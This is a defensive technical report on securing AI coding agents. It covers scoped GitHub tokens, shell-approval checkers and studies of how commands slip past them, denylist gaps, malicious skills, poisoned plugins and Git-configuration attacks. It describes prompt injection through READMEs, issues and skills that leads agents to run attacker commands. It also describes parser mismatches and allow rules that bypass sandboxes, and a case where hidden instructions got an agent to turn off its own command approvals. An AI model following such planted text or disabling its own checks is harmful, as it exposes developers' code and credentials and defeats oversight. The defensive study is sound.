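A fine-grained token is a personal access token for which the developer chooses the repositories, permissions and expiry date. In its manual, GitHub advises supplying it through `GH_TOKEN`, because storing it as the main login can cause confusing behaviour when gh requests something the token doesn't cover. Each token covers the repositories of only one user or organisation, so a freelancer with five clients needs at least five tokens. Some organisations also require an administrator to approve each one.

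A GitHub App has an identity separate from any person's account. The developer installs it on chosen repositories and uses its private key to obtain installation tokens, which authenticate requests as the app. The tokens last an hour, according to *Stateless GitHub App installation tokens rolled out* (GitHub, 2026). The separate identity helps after an incident because GitHub's records show the app's name beside the agent's actions. But the private key has to stay where the agent can't read it, since anyone with the key can make new tokens indefinitely.

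Long sessions need a separate way to refresh the token, because gh does not refresh one it receives through `GH_TOKEN`. Installation tokens also don't work with every gh command, and GitHub's developers filter gh's own tests to match what these tokens can do. A smaller problem is that the tokens grew this year from 40 characters to about 520, so a log filter that matches the old length will miss the new ones.

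Apps are becoming easier to restrict. GitHub (2026) introduced narrower permissions for them in October, partly to help developers stop using older personal tokens. Suzuki's tool, ghtkn, uses a different kind of app token that acts for the user but works only where the app is installed, so a developer's personal app can't open an employer's repositories, for instance. ghtkn encrypts its refresh token under a passphrase and never shares it with other programs, but any program can still request an eight-hour access token while ghtkn is unlocked. According to oaoage's *GitHub* (2026), a Japanese news report, newly registered apps will be able to issue only expiring user tokens from 5 January 2027. Tokens issued before then are unaffected.

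A read-only token, which in practice is a fine-grained or app token without write permissions, stops the agent from posting through GitHub. But if the shell can reach the open internet, a misled agent can still read private code with the token and send it to any web server. The token therefore works best alongside a sandbox that restricts the network. For an agent that only sorts a public project's issues, it may be simpler to give the token no access to private repositories. The agent can then keep its permission to post, because the token gives it no private code to leak.

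With a proxy, the agent never holds the GitHub token, so planted text can't make the agent print it. The agent sends its requests to the proxy, which checks them, adds the token and forwards them to GitHub. But the agent can still misuse the token's authority by making requests that the proxy accepts, just as Hardy's compiler misused a permission it held legitimately. The proxy's rules therefore have to cover the repository, the action and, for GraphQL, the content of the query.

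gh gained an experimental setting in September 2026 that sends its API traffic through another host, which looks like a convenient way to install a proxy. GitHub's release notes warn that the setting "is not a security boundary" because some requests may still go to the original host. Git traffic and logins continue to use the original host by design. A developer who wants a real boundary has to remove the login from the agent's environment and block direct connections to GitHub.

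For one developer on a laptop, a fine-grained token limited to the current repository is probably the best place to start, with write permission only if the task requires it. It takes a few minutes to create and would have prevented the leak between repositories in both the MCP case and GitLost, but like the other credentials, it doesn't make text from strangers any more trustworthy. An app is worth the extra work when a team needs to distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's.

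The usual mistake is to add the narrow token but leave the broad one in place. If the agent clears `GH_TOKEN`, gh goes back to the stored browser login. If the developer chose SSH for Git when logging in, pushes use an SSH key, which the token's limits don't affect. The agent needs to run in a container or under a separate user account that has neither the stored login nor the key. To test this setup from the inside, the developer can try to read a private test repository that the token doesn't cover, first with `GH_TOKEN` set and then without it, and then try to clone the repository over SSH. All three attempts should fail.

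## Checking the assumptions about shell commands

A narrower GitHub token limits what one program can do, but the shell tool can start any program on the machine. Most harnesses control the shell tool by checking the command string before passing it to the shell. The string is a short program in the shell's language, so the checker has to predict how the shell will interpret it, and an approval is only as reliable as that prediction.

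### From a string to its effects

Suppose an agent wants a list of unfinished work in a project's Python files and proposes this command:

`grep -n "TODO" src/*.py > notes.txt`

According to *3.1.1 Shell Operation* in GNU's Bash manual, Bash next splits the string into words and operators, using the quotation marks to tell which characters belong together. It then groups the words into commands. This string contains one command, but a semicolon outside the quotation marks would have started another.

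Bash then performs expansion, replacing some of the words. Here it replaces `src/*.py` with the names of all the matching files, so `grep` may receive fifty words in place of the one the agent wrote. Other expansions insert the value of a variable, or the output of another command that Bash has to run first. GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions* specifies a fixed order, in which Bash removes quotation marks last.

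Bash then opens `notes.txt` for writing and removes the redirection from the arguments it passes to `grep`. Although `grep` only searches and prints, the command changes a file because the shell redirects the output there.

To find `grep`, Bash looks first for a shell function with that name, then for a command built into the shell, and then through a list of directories, according to GNU's *3.7.2 Command Search and Execution*. It runs the program it finds, passing it the remaining words as arguments along with the shell's environment variables. An assignment in front of a command changes the environment for that command alone (GNU, *3.7.4 Environment*), so it can alter what a program does without changing the program's name or arguments.

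From this point, the program interprets its own arguments and may start other programs. An approval based on the command string relies on an assumption at every stage.

| Stage | Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The checker finds the same commands in the string as Bash does | Syntax that the two handle differently |
| Expansion | The program receives the words that the checker saw | A file name that looks like an option, or a variable with an unexpected value |
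| Redirection | The shell writes only to files that the checker has considered | Output sent to a script or a settings file |
| Finding the program | The name leads to the program the developer has in mind | Another program or function with the same name, found earlier in the search |
| Arguments | The options keep the program to its usual job | An option that names an output file |
| Environment | No variable changes what the program does | An assignment that points the program to different settings |
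| Further programs | The program starts nothing that the developer would have refused | An option, setting or project file that names another program |

Claude Code has safeguards for several of these rows. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness splits a compound command into its parts and requires permission for each one. It checks the target of a redirection against the rules for editing files. In manual mode, it prompts the developer about any command it cannot fully parse. It also prompts the developer when a wildcard appears with a program such as `find` or `sort`, because the program could treat a matching file name as an option that deletes or writes something.

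### Where approval and execution come apart

Li built ParseGap to find out how often such assumptions fail in practice, and sorted the failures by where they arise.

In a parsing failure, the checker and the shell parse the same string differently. Li found seven defects of this kind. One was in tree-sitter-bash, an open-source parser used by Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI. Given a certain two-line input, the parser treated the second command as part of the first command's arguments, so neither product checked the second command against its deny rules. Li reported the newly found defects to the vendors and maintainers on 22 November 2026 and withheld the exact inputs for those still unpatched.

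In a utility failure, the checker parses the command the same way Bash does, but an approved program does more than its name suggests. Several programs known for displaying or sorting text can also write to a file or start another program. A better parser would not prevent this failure, because the checker has already parsed the command correctly. The checker must also account for what each program's options do.

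The remaining kind of failure is the one already mentioned in Codex, where approving a command switches off the sandbox. Li ran 55 utility cases in Codex's read-only sandbox without any allow rules, and none made a lasting change to a file. After Li added allow rules for common inspection programs, 39 of the 55 cases matched a rule and lost the sandbox's protection, even in read-only mode.

Li counts this as a defect, but OpenAI documents it. Its description of Codex rules defines `allow` as "Run the command outside the sandbox without prompting." OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes its own engineers using allow rules this way for common, harmless commands. The danger is that a developer selects read-only mode, later adds an allow rule to stop repeated prompts, and doesn't realise that the rule overrides the mode.

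### What ParseGap measured

Li tested eight production agents. ParseGap ran each command through the vendor's unmodified checker and separately ran the same string in Bash inside an isolated container, recording which programs started and which files changed. A violation was a command that the checker allowed but whose effects broke the policy. Commands that had no forbidden effect when they ran weren't treated as attacks, so they didn't count for or against the checker.

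The table compares three of the test sets under the main policy, which allowed only reading. The grammar cases combine features of shell syntax, the utility cases use only approved programs, and the harmless commands show how often each checker would interrupt ordinary work.

| Agent | Grammar cases wrongly allowed (of 405) | Utility cases wrongly allowed (of 55) | Harmless commands not approved automatically (of 161) |
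|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 3.7% | 9 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 1.5% | 20 | 28 |
| Codex | 3.0% | 39 | 37 |
| Gemini CLI | 4.0% | 41 | 6 |
| OpenCode | 3.7% | 41 | 4 |
| Roo Code | 55.8% | 41 | 4 |
| Cline | 44.0% | 44 | 0, under a different rule set |
| Qwen Code | 54.6% | 47 | 3 |

Gemini CLI and OpenCode did well on grammar but allowed three-quarters of the utility cases. Mistral Vibe has 15 hand-written guards for individual programs, and 20 cases got past them. Continue allowed the fewest cases, partly because it so often asks the developer for approval. In recorded sessions of real agents, it would have asked about 384 of 564 read-only steps.

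These counts show that every checker trusted programs it should have examined more closely. They aren't an estimate of how often ordinary commands cause harm, because Li designed the utility cases from the programs' manuals to produce a forbidden effect.

Li traced the failures to 17 root causes. Fifteen are defects in enforcement: the seven in parsing; one in the order in which rules apply; five involving utilities, variables or redirections; and two involving the sandbox or a risk classifier. The other two are permissive default settings for running without a user present.

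A checker's wrong verdict matters only if a model issues the command, so Li ran the complete products with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and asked them directly to run the test commands. All 16 combinations of agent and model produced a forbidden effect, 14 of them despite rules meant to prevent it. Attacks worked in 56 of the 66 trials with such rules. Of the ten that failed, six failed because the model made no shell call, and only two because a checker blocked the command as written.

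Those trials show what gets past the checkers once a model cooperates, but give little evidence of how often planted text would make it cooperate. A smaller test put the instructions in a README instead. Across OpenCode and Roo Code, 12 of 18 attempts worked, 9 of 9 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 3 of 9 with DeepSeek.

Vendors have been repairing flaws of this kind for some time. Li counted 171 public security advisories about bypassing shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenClaw accounts for 113 of them, and ten mainstream agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, account for the other 58. The counts are a poor way to rank products, because a project that publishes every flaw looks worse than one that repairs them quietly. None of the three vendors published an advisory after Comment and Control, for example. Adversa AI's *GuardFall* describes the same mismatch between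 the text a filter inspects and the command Bash executes. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that only Continue blocked every bypass tested.

The register's test for ripgrep uses the same method on a small scale. A developer can extend the test to every kind of command that an allow rule covers, and narrow the rule if a command starts an unexpected program or changes an unexpected file.

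### Why lists of forbidden commands stay incomplete

Many developers respond to a dangerous command by adding it to a denylist, a list of command patterns that the harness must refuse. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, examined 1,709 of these lists from public projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They worked out which file operations each list was meant to prevent, such as reading or deleting certain files, then searched a standard Debian Linux system for other commands with the same effect. They had a language model suggest candidates and tested each one in a sandbox.

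Depending on the operation, between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists meant to block it missed at least one command that performs it. The true figures could be higher, because the model may not have generated every alternative command.

Chen and Lin found that less widely used programs were more likely to be missing from the lists. Programs that can perform several of the operations also got past more lists, with a median of 664 compared with 281 for programs that perform only one. List authors may leave versatile programs off deliberately because they need those programs for other work.

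The data contradicted the third explanation, that people writing the lists miss programs whose dangerous abilities aren't obvious. Commands that got past a list were much more common among programs whose short help pages describe the dangerous operation. The information was available, but there was too much of it for someone writing a few rules to cover.

To complete a list of blocked commands, its author would have to add 217 commands on average to prevent a protected file from being read, and 54 more to prevent it from being deleted. Those counts are for one standard system, and every newly installed program could add to them. They also exclude network access, which Chen and Lin did not test.

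Patterns for restricting a command's arguments have similar gaps. Anthropic calls them "fragile" and gives the example of a rule meant to limit a download program to one website. The rule can miss a request that puts an option first, uses a different protocol, follows a redirect or takes the address from a variable.

Chen and Lin inferred each author's aim from the commands on the list, but some authors may have wanted only to prevent accidents. A short denylist is more useful for that, because an agent that makes an honest mistake will probably use the most common command. Anthropic says its own deny rules cover the form of a command that Claude usually produces, but that each rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". An attacker can choose an unusual form, and an overeager agent may find one after a refusal.

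### Allowing an interpreter allows everything

The opposite mistake is to write an allow rule that covers too much. This can happen with interpreters, which are programs that run code in a language such as Python or JavaScript. A developer who allows every command beginning with `python` may be thinking of one harmless script, but the rule covers any Python program, including one that deletes files, reads credentials, contacts a server or starts a shell.

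A deny rule that blocks a command doesn't prevent the same action by other means. For example, Python code can delete a file without running the usual deletion command. Anthropic's documentation also warns that rules protecting particular files don't stop a script that opens those files itself.

A package runner, such as `npx`, starts a program supplied by a software package. Other runners start commands in a prepared environment or a container. A reader can tell almost nothing about what will happen from the runner's name, because the command it starts comes afterwards. Anthropic notes that an allow rule for everything after `devbox run` would permit a command that deletes the whole project. It advises writing a separate rule for each inner command, such as `devbox run npm test`. Even that rule doesn't fully control what runs, because the project's own files determine what `npm test` does.

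Chen and Lin found by experiment that Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of interpreters, package runners and shells. Commands on the list go to the classifier even when a user's allow rules would approve them. The list lacked a standard utility that can also run arbitrary code, and Chen and Lin reported the omission to Anthropic.

### Checking a plan and running the same plan

ShellPlan, the program whose proof rests on assumptions A1 and A2, is Li's remedy for the second reading of the string. It handles a command in four steps:

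1. It translates the string into a plan, which sets out the programs, their arguments, any redirections and the order in which everything runs. It accepts only part of Bash's syntax and refers anything else to the developer.
2. It checks the plan against what the policy expressly permits. For 20 utilities, it has a specification of the acceptable options, the number of file names and the variables that a command may set.
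3. It performs the expansions itself and checks the resulting arguments again.
4. It starts each program directly through the operating system, passing the arguments as a list. No shell ever receives the text.

ShellPlan also does not change the sandbox, so an approval cannot remove it. The specifications proved essential. An earlier prototype without them still allowed 32 of the 55 utility cases, even though it also ran only what it had parsed.

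Li compared four arrangements using ten models, each of which attempted nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2 milliseconds |
| A language model that judged each command | 6 | 87 | 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1 millisecond |

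The fall from 93 to 74 completed tasks overstates how much ShellPlan would hinder a developer with a strong model. Nobody was available to approve commands during the test, so any command that ShellPlan referred to the developer failed. Four of the ten harmless tasks also specified syntax that ShellPlan doesn't support, to test whether the models could find another way. The six most capable models completed 56 of their 60 tasks with ShellPlan, compared with all 60 without it. The four smaller models completed 18 of their 40 tasks, down from 33.

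Recorded sessions from real projects give a better idea of how often ShellPlan interrupts the user. In one collection, it approved 343 of 456 read-only steps. In another, from the agent OpenHands, it approved none of 108, because every command began by changing directory, which ShellPlan cannot yet track. Supporting directory changes would remove many of the interruptions.

The security result should be read as cautiously as the 0 of 720 in Anthropic's test, because the 90 attack runs repeated nine tasks with ten models. The upper bound on the attacks' true success rate is about 3 per cent if all 90 runs were independent, and about 28 per cent if only the nine tasks were. Two other results are stronger evidence. ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 attack commands in Li's larger collection, and no attack succeeded in a separate set of 250 runs.

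Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, presents a checker that judges a structured description of an action instead of shell text. The description includes the operation, the program's identity and the files affected once any links have been followed. A separate component translates command strings into this form, and reports that it cannot decide when it meets a pipeline or a nested command. Without the checker, 25 of 65 test inputs had effects they should not have had. None did when the checker was present, and it blocked no harmless input.

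Jing also put 50 deliberate faults into the checker to see whether its tests would detect them. The tests caught 46, which is a good result, but the four they missed show that a checker can pass all its tests and still contain a fault. Jing acknowledges that the design doesn't carry information from one statement to the next and can't detect effects outside the file system, such as a message sent over the network.

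### What ShellPlan's proof leaves out

Li proved that ShellPlan runs only the plan it has approved, apart from a few fixed checks of its own. The further limit on which programs start and which files change depends on assumptions A1 and A2, so it doesn't apply to `pytest`, `make` or `npm`, even when a developer permits them. In the recorded sessions, under a setting that permitted `pytest`, ShellPlan allowed 44 commands that broke the stated policy, all of them `pytest` runs. The proof doesn't cover secrecy either, because Li's threat model leaves out reading files outside the workspace.

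Li tested whether ShellPlan produces the same output as Bash, but did not prove that it does. All 343 comparisons in one set of recorded sessions matched exactly. In a larger set of commands, one printed the wrong text because ShellPlan handled the input to a nested command differently than Bash does. The mismatch broke no security rule, but an agent could base its next edit on the wrong output.

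A proof about the design also gives little evidence that the code implements it correctly. Reviews of two earlier versions of ShellPlan found 14 security flaws. Li found one more gap in the final version. A directory prepared in advance with symbolic links could get past the check that protects Git's own files, but only when the policy allows writing.

ShellPlan controls only the commands that reach it. When Li connected it to Codex, ShellPlan stopped all five read-only attacks that had worked against Codex alone. But Codex itself runs Git at startup, before the model's first turn. In a project marked as untrusted, that Git command started a program named in the repository's configuration. The program ran outside the sandbox, and no checker had anything to examine because the agent had not issued a command.

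## Checking the assumptions about local scripts and configuration files

In Li's Codex test, the setting that made Git start another program was in a file on the developer's disk. Cloning a repository, installing a package and asking an agent to write code all add files that the developer hasn't read, and any of those files can run with the full permissions of the developer's account. People still tend to trust local files more than web pages, partly because they remember putting many of them on the disk themselves.

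### Where local scripts come from

The threat model should record who could have written the current version of each script the agent may run.

| Origin | Who could have written the current version | What the developer has probably read |
|---|---|---|
| The developer wrote it | The developer, and anyone or anything that has edited it since | All of it, at the time |
| It came with a repository | Anyone whose change the project accepted; on an unmerged branch, whoever proposed it | The parts they have worked on |
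| A dependency installed it | The package's maintainers, or someone who has taken over one of their accounts | Almost none of it |
| The agent has just written or edited it | The model, influenced by everything in its context | A summary, or a quick look at the changes |

A script's origin can change while the file stays where it is. If an agent edits one line of a deployment script that the developer wrote last year, the developer should treat the script as the agent's work until somebody has read the change, because a web page the agent read earlier may have influenced that line. Removing the agent's terminal access doesn't fully solve this problem. Liu and colleagues found that attacks could still succeed by putting malicious calls into source code that developers would later run themselves, and a command the developer types doesn't go through the harness's approval step.

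Dependencies are risky even before anyone uses them, because many package managers can run a package's scripts during installation. Willison's link-blog entry *6th March 2026* (2026) describes an attack on the project behind Cline, a coding assistant. The project used an agent to sort incoming issues, and an attacker could use an issue's title to get that agent to install a package of the attacker's choosing.

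A well-known package can also become dangerous. *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* mentions an attack on Axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million downloads a week. The attacker took over the lead maintainer's account and published two versions that installed remote-control malware. The malware then replaced itself with clean files, so a developer who inspected the package afterwards might have found nothing wrong.

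### What a test command runs

When an agent runs `npm test`, npm reads the command labelled `test` in the project's `package.json` file and passes it to a shell. That command could start a test program, delete a folder, or do both. `make` similarly runs commands from the project's Makefile. `pytest` executes Python files it finds in the project, including helper files it loads before the first test.

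Approving `npm test` approves the project's definition of the command, any scripts it calls, the tests, the code they run and the installed packages that code uses. In most projects, nobody has read all of that. An allow rule also extends the approval to every future version of those files.

Suppose a developer reads the definition of `npm test` on Monday, finds it harmless and adds an allow rule for it. On Tuesday, the developer asks the agent to review a stranger's proposed change, which edits a helper file that the tests load. When the agent runs `npm test`, the rule still matches because the command string is the same, and the stranger's code runs under the developer's account.

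The assumption that the test command runs only code the developer has reviewed is false for almost any project with dependencies. A better assumption is that nothing the test command starts can read the developer's credentials. A sandbox can enforce this, and the developer can check it by adding a harmless test that tries to open a dummy credential file. Changing the assumption is better than blocking test commands, because an agent needs to run tests to find out whether its changes work.

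### When review and execution come apart

A review is reliable only if the version that runs is the version someone read, and if the script's text determines what it does.

The simplest attack is to edit the script after the developer has reviewed it. A harness could guard against this by recording a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents, when the developer approves the script, and refusing to run the script if the hash has changed. But the hash would cover only that file, so an attacker could instead change another file that the script calls.

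A script can also fetch some of its code while it runs. Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated this for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (June 2026). They asked Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running. The agent read the setup notes, installed the requirements and got an error message with a command to initialise the project. It ran the command, which started a script in the repository that fetched a value from the internet and executed it.

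The attacker got an interactive shell running as the developer, with access to any API keys in the environment. The developer's terminal showed two lines of ordinary setup messages. The attacker could also change the fetched value at any time without modifying the repository, so a description of the attack that was correct one day might be wrong the next.

The payload was never in the repository, so Hall and Engelbrecht are right that no scanner or human reviewer would have caught it. But the script's text showed that it would execute whatever it received, and a careful reviewer could have rejected it for that alone. The demonstration is better evidence that people and agents skip this kind of review than that review is useless. Hall and Engelbrecht also report no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often.

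One recommendation is that agents show the contents of any script a setup command will run, along with anything the script will fetch. Showing the script is practical, but showing the fetched content is harder because a server can send one reply for the preview and another when the script runs. To prevent this, the harness would have to save the first reply and make the script use it.

The code that runs can also differ from the version someone reviewed. This happened with plugins, packages that add features to an agent and can include instructions, scripts and connections to MCP servers. To stop a plugin's owner from replacing reviewed code, marketplaces pin each plugin to a commit hash, which identifies one exact snapshot. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that four major coding agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received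 it.

Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make the same request deliver different code. The agent would install that code and report a clean installation at the pinned commit (Constantin 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). With automatic updates on, the victim didn't have to click anything (Sakis 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 fixed the flaw. As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for GitHub Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

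The attacker must control the plugin's repository, which rules out most strangers. AIR Security argues that this control is not especially hard to get, and reports that 925 skills were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. It sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. There is little doubt that the flaw existed, since Anthropic and OpenAI both fixed it. Constantin describes the fix as a single line that compares the installed snapshot with the pin and stops if they differ.

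### Files that take effect later

Many files that don't look like programs affect what runs on a machine. An agent with an unrestricted shell can write to all the files in the table below, because the developer can. The last column covers an agent that can write only inside the workspace.

| File | What reads it | When it takes effect | Can an agent limited to the workspace write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
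| Agent instruction files | The harness, which adds them to the context | Usually at the start of a session, or when the agent works in a particular folder | Yes for a project's file; no for the developer's personal one |
| Skills | The harness and the model, which may also run scripts in the skill | When the model or the developer selects the skill | Yes for a project's skills; no for personal ones |
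| Plugins | The harness | After installation or an update, often in every later session | Usually no, because the installed copies are outside the project |
| Editor tasks and settings | The code editor, including any agent built into it | When someone opens the project, starts a task or changes a setting | Yes for a project's settings |
| Git hooks and configuration | Git | Hooks run at certain Git actions; configuration applies to each Git command | Usually yes, because they are normally in the project's `.git` directory |
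| Package scripts | The package manager | During installation, testing or building | Yes, and ordinary work often requires it |
| Shell start-up files | The shell | When a new shell starts, such as in the next terminal window | No, because they are normally in the home directory |

A "Yes" in that column assumes the harness adds no protection. Instruction files can be dangerous even without code, as the poisoned rule files in AIShellJack showed.

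An edit to a local script or configuration file can look harmless because nothing happens until another program reads the file, possibly with more access than the agent had. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which instructions hidden in source files could lead GitHub Copilot to change the editor's settings so that terminal commands no longer needed approval. The case contradicted the assumption that an edit inside the workspace could not change the agent's own permissions. Microsoft fixed this instance in August 2025, but Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* calls the ability of agents to modify their own environment a "not uncommon design flaw".

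Configuration files can also be malicious when they arrive. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports on GitSpawn, a group of eight flaws that Manifold Security found in seven command-line agents. The agents ran Git in the background to check the current branch and which files had changed. One of Git's performance settings names a program to help with this, and the agents used whatever program the repository specified. That program ran with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox, without an approval prompt.

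Cloning doesn't copy Git's settings, so GitSpawn works only when the repository arrives as files with its `.git` directory intact, for example in an archive or on a shared drive. A downloaded archive of a project is therefore riskier than a clone, although they look the same in an editor. Cloning is not a complete defence, because someone can place a second Git repository among a project's ordinary files. VPN Central's *Cursor AI coding agent flaw lets malicious repositories run code* advises teams to update Cursor to version 2.5 or later, search projects for embedded repositories and watch for unexpected hooks.

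### How common malicious skills are

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task. Developers often download skills from public registries. The security company Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 of these skills and found critical security issues in 13.4 per cent. The share rises to 36.82 per cent when less serious flaws are included.

These percentages are the share of skills that scanners flagged, not the share that attack their users. Snyk's headline mentions 1,467 malicious payloads, but that number is 36.82 per cent of 3,984, so it counts the skills with any flaw. Manual review confirmed 76 malicious payloads, eight of which were still publicly available when Snyk published. The scanners combine fixed rules with judgments by language models, according to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. A "critical" rating is a good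 reason to examine a skill but doesn't establish that its author meant harm.

If each of the 76 payloads was in a different skill, about 1.9 per cent of the skills were malicious. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites another study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 0.16 per cent. The studies used different collections and methods, which could explain the gap. A developer who installed 20 skills at random would have about a 32 per cent chance of getting at least one malicious skill at the higher rate, and about 3 per cent at the lower one. Developers don't choose at random, but a low rate per skill can still matter when they install several.

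Liu and colleagues note that publishing a skill to a registry takes only a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review. *Agent Plugins 1.0* (2026) points out that a new shared standard for plugins includes no way to verify a plugin's author and does not restrict the programs a plugin starts. Red Hat (2026) adds that trust passes along a chain in which a skill can invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server, and each of these has all the user's permissions.

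### How agents respond to a malicious skill

Yang and colleagues also tested what agents do once a malicious skill is in the project. They took 471 Linux commands from a public library that security teams use to imitate attacks. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 skills. Each skill presented its command as a required step before any other work.

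The researchers then asked two agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, to review the available skills before building a simple web app. The harness approved every action automatically, and each run had a 120-second limit. Across 5,629 completed runs, they counted an attack as successful if the agent said it would run the command or confirmed that it had. They report two success rates for each agent, with and without a correction to the automatic scoring.

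| Result | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Runs counted as successful attacks | 95.5 to 96.1% | 71.6 to 74.0% |
| Success rate for commands meant to steal data | 95.5% | 38.5% |
| Runs in which the agent explicitly recognised a threat | 17 of 2,816 | 95 of 2,813 |

The choice of model to write the descriptions made little difference. When an attack failed, the agent had usually ignored the required step or mentioned it without committing to it. In 74 runs, Qwen Code declined the step because it seemed irrelevant to building a web app, and did not identify it as dangerous. An attacker could probably get past that objection by matching the skill to the task.

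These rates mostly measure stated intentions. A separate check confirmed that the command had run in only one of the 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the time limit and the sandbox, but it is unclear how many of the stated intentions would have led to damage.

Qwen Code's transcripts were also difficult to score. Three language models judged each one, and their individual estimates of the rate ranged from 22.4 to 94.8 per cent. The combined verdict was more reliable than that spread suggests. One of the researchers labelled a sample of transcripts without seeing the verdicts, and those labels implied a rate of 70.9 per cent.

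Yang and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on the risk, because a real attacker could use more elaborate wording. That is hard to accept as a general claim, because several features of the experiment would tend to raise the rate. The prompt directed the agents to the skills and told them to carry out the necessary steps, nobody was there to refuse, and a stated intention was enough to count towards the rate. The experiment also left out Claude Code and Codex. The two agents it tested usually treated a skill as a set of instructions to follow, so it makes sense to check a skill for hostile content before installing it.

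### Choosing controls

When a developer first opens a project, the harness shows a trust prompt. The developer has had little chance to read anything by then, and one answer covers every file. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes flaws that let a cloned repository run code outside the sandbox after a single keypress, or with no keypress on build servers.

The prompt may also appear too late. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, GitSpawn's code ran before the user had accepted the prompt. The Hacker News reports that in November 2025 Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running the Git command before the prompt, but Manifold found the same behaviour in a version from June 2026. Anthropic blocked that route again within three versions, but a second route still worked on 1 September. Two popular code editors had the same weakness in 2021. A developer who relies on the prompt should therefore test it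 after each update, using a project whose settings try to start a harmless program.

Answering "no" for an unfamiliar project is still worthwhile, because it turns off whatever the harness makes conditional on the answer. The prompt is least useful for a project the developer already trusts, since a hostile change can arrive months after the answer.

Write protection prevents the agent from changing files that later execute. It works best for files that an agent rarely needs to edit, such as Git hooks, editor settings, shell start-up files and the agent's permission settings. It is impractical for tests and package scripts, because editing them is part of the agent's job. For those files, the harness could show the developer the changes before running a command that uses them.

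A list of protected paths, like a list of forbidden commands, can be incomplete. Cohen (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 4*, found that Cursor's sandbox protected the usual location of Git's configuration but missed other places where Git can keep it. File names can also be misleading. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* describes GhostApproval, in which a malicious repository used symbolic links, files that point to other files, to lead agents outside the workspace. The security company Wiz reported the problem to six vendors, and Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed it. A check therefore has to follow each link to the real file before allowing the agent to write there. Even then, write protection doesn't help against files that were already malicious when they arrived.

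Verified pins protect against unannounced changes to reviewed code. Red Hat warns that installing a plugin without a pin fetches whatever is on the project's main branch at that moment, so one malicious commit reaches everyone who installs afterwards. As Plugin4Shell showed, a pin prevents this only if the harness checks that the installed code matches the pin. The check does not make up for a poor review, and it would not have stopped the 0DIN attack, because a correctly pinned script can still fetch new commands. Pins also delay security fixes, so someone has to review and approve updates regularly.

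Running an unfamiliar project in a disposable environment is the only one of these controls that doesn't rely on someone having read the code. The developer creates a container or virtual machine for one project, keeps personal credentials out of it and deletes it afterwards. In the 0DIN case, the attacker would still have got a shell, but without the developer's SSH keys or cloud logins, and deleting the environment would have removed anything the attacker left behind.

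This precaution is most valuable for code from people the developer doesn't know. Microsoft (2026) identified a campaign that sent developers malicious repositories disguised as web projects and technical assessments for job applicants. An applicant has a strong reason to run the code and little reason to spend an hour auditing it first.

The environment has to be disposable in practice. An agent running inside it needs a credential to reach its language model, and hostile code may be able to steal it. A separate key with a low spending limit reduces the loss. The developer also needs a safe way to bring finished work out, because programs on the main machine may act on the files. A plain-text list of changes, which the developer reads before applying, is safer than a copy of the whole folder, which would include the `.git` directory and any hostile settings that GitSpawn could use.

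## Deciding how far to rely on approval of commands

Developers who run an agent on their main machine usually count on the approval gate to stop a dangerous command. Whether a person or a classifier decides what to approve, the gate protects the developer only if four assumptions are true.

| Assumption about the approver | How it can fail with a person | How it can fail with a classifier |
|---|---|---|
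| It sees the real command | A long one-line command is hard to read | The shell interprets the string differently |
| It understands the effects | `make clean` doesn't show which files the Makefile will delete | The harmful code is in a program that the command starts |
| It pays attention | The developer has already answered fifty prompts | A classifier doesn't tire, but an allow rule can keep a command from reaching it |
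| It can tell whether the developer's request covers the command | The developer has lost track of the task | The classifier takes a vague request for permission |

The mismatches that Li found between checkers and shells break the first assumption. Studies of people and classifiers give evidence on the other three.

### How developers answer prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. OpenAI reports that Auto-review, its automated approver for Codex, approved 99.1 per cent of requests to leave the sandbox in a sample of internal use. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, which is more informative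 than the approval rate alone. A plan gives them more to disagree with, but the gap suggests that people also think harder about a description of the work than about a single command.

Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for the shell. Anthropic adds that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent have rules for interpreters, which permit almost as much. It doesn't say whether those are percentages of all users or only of users with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed.

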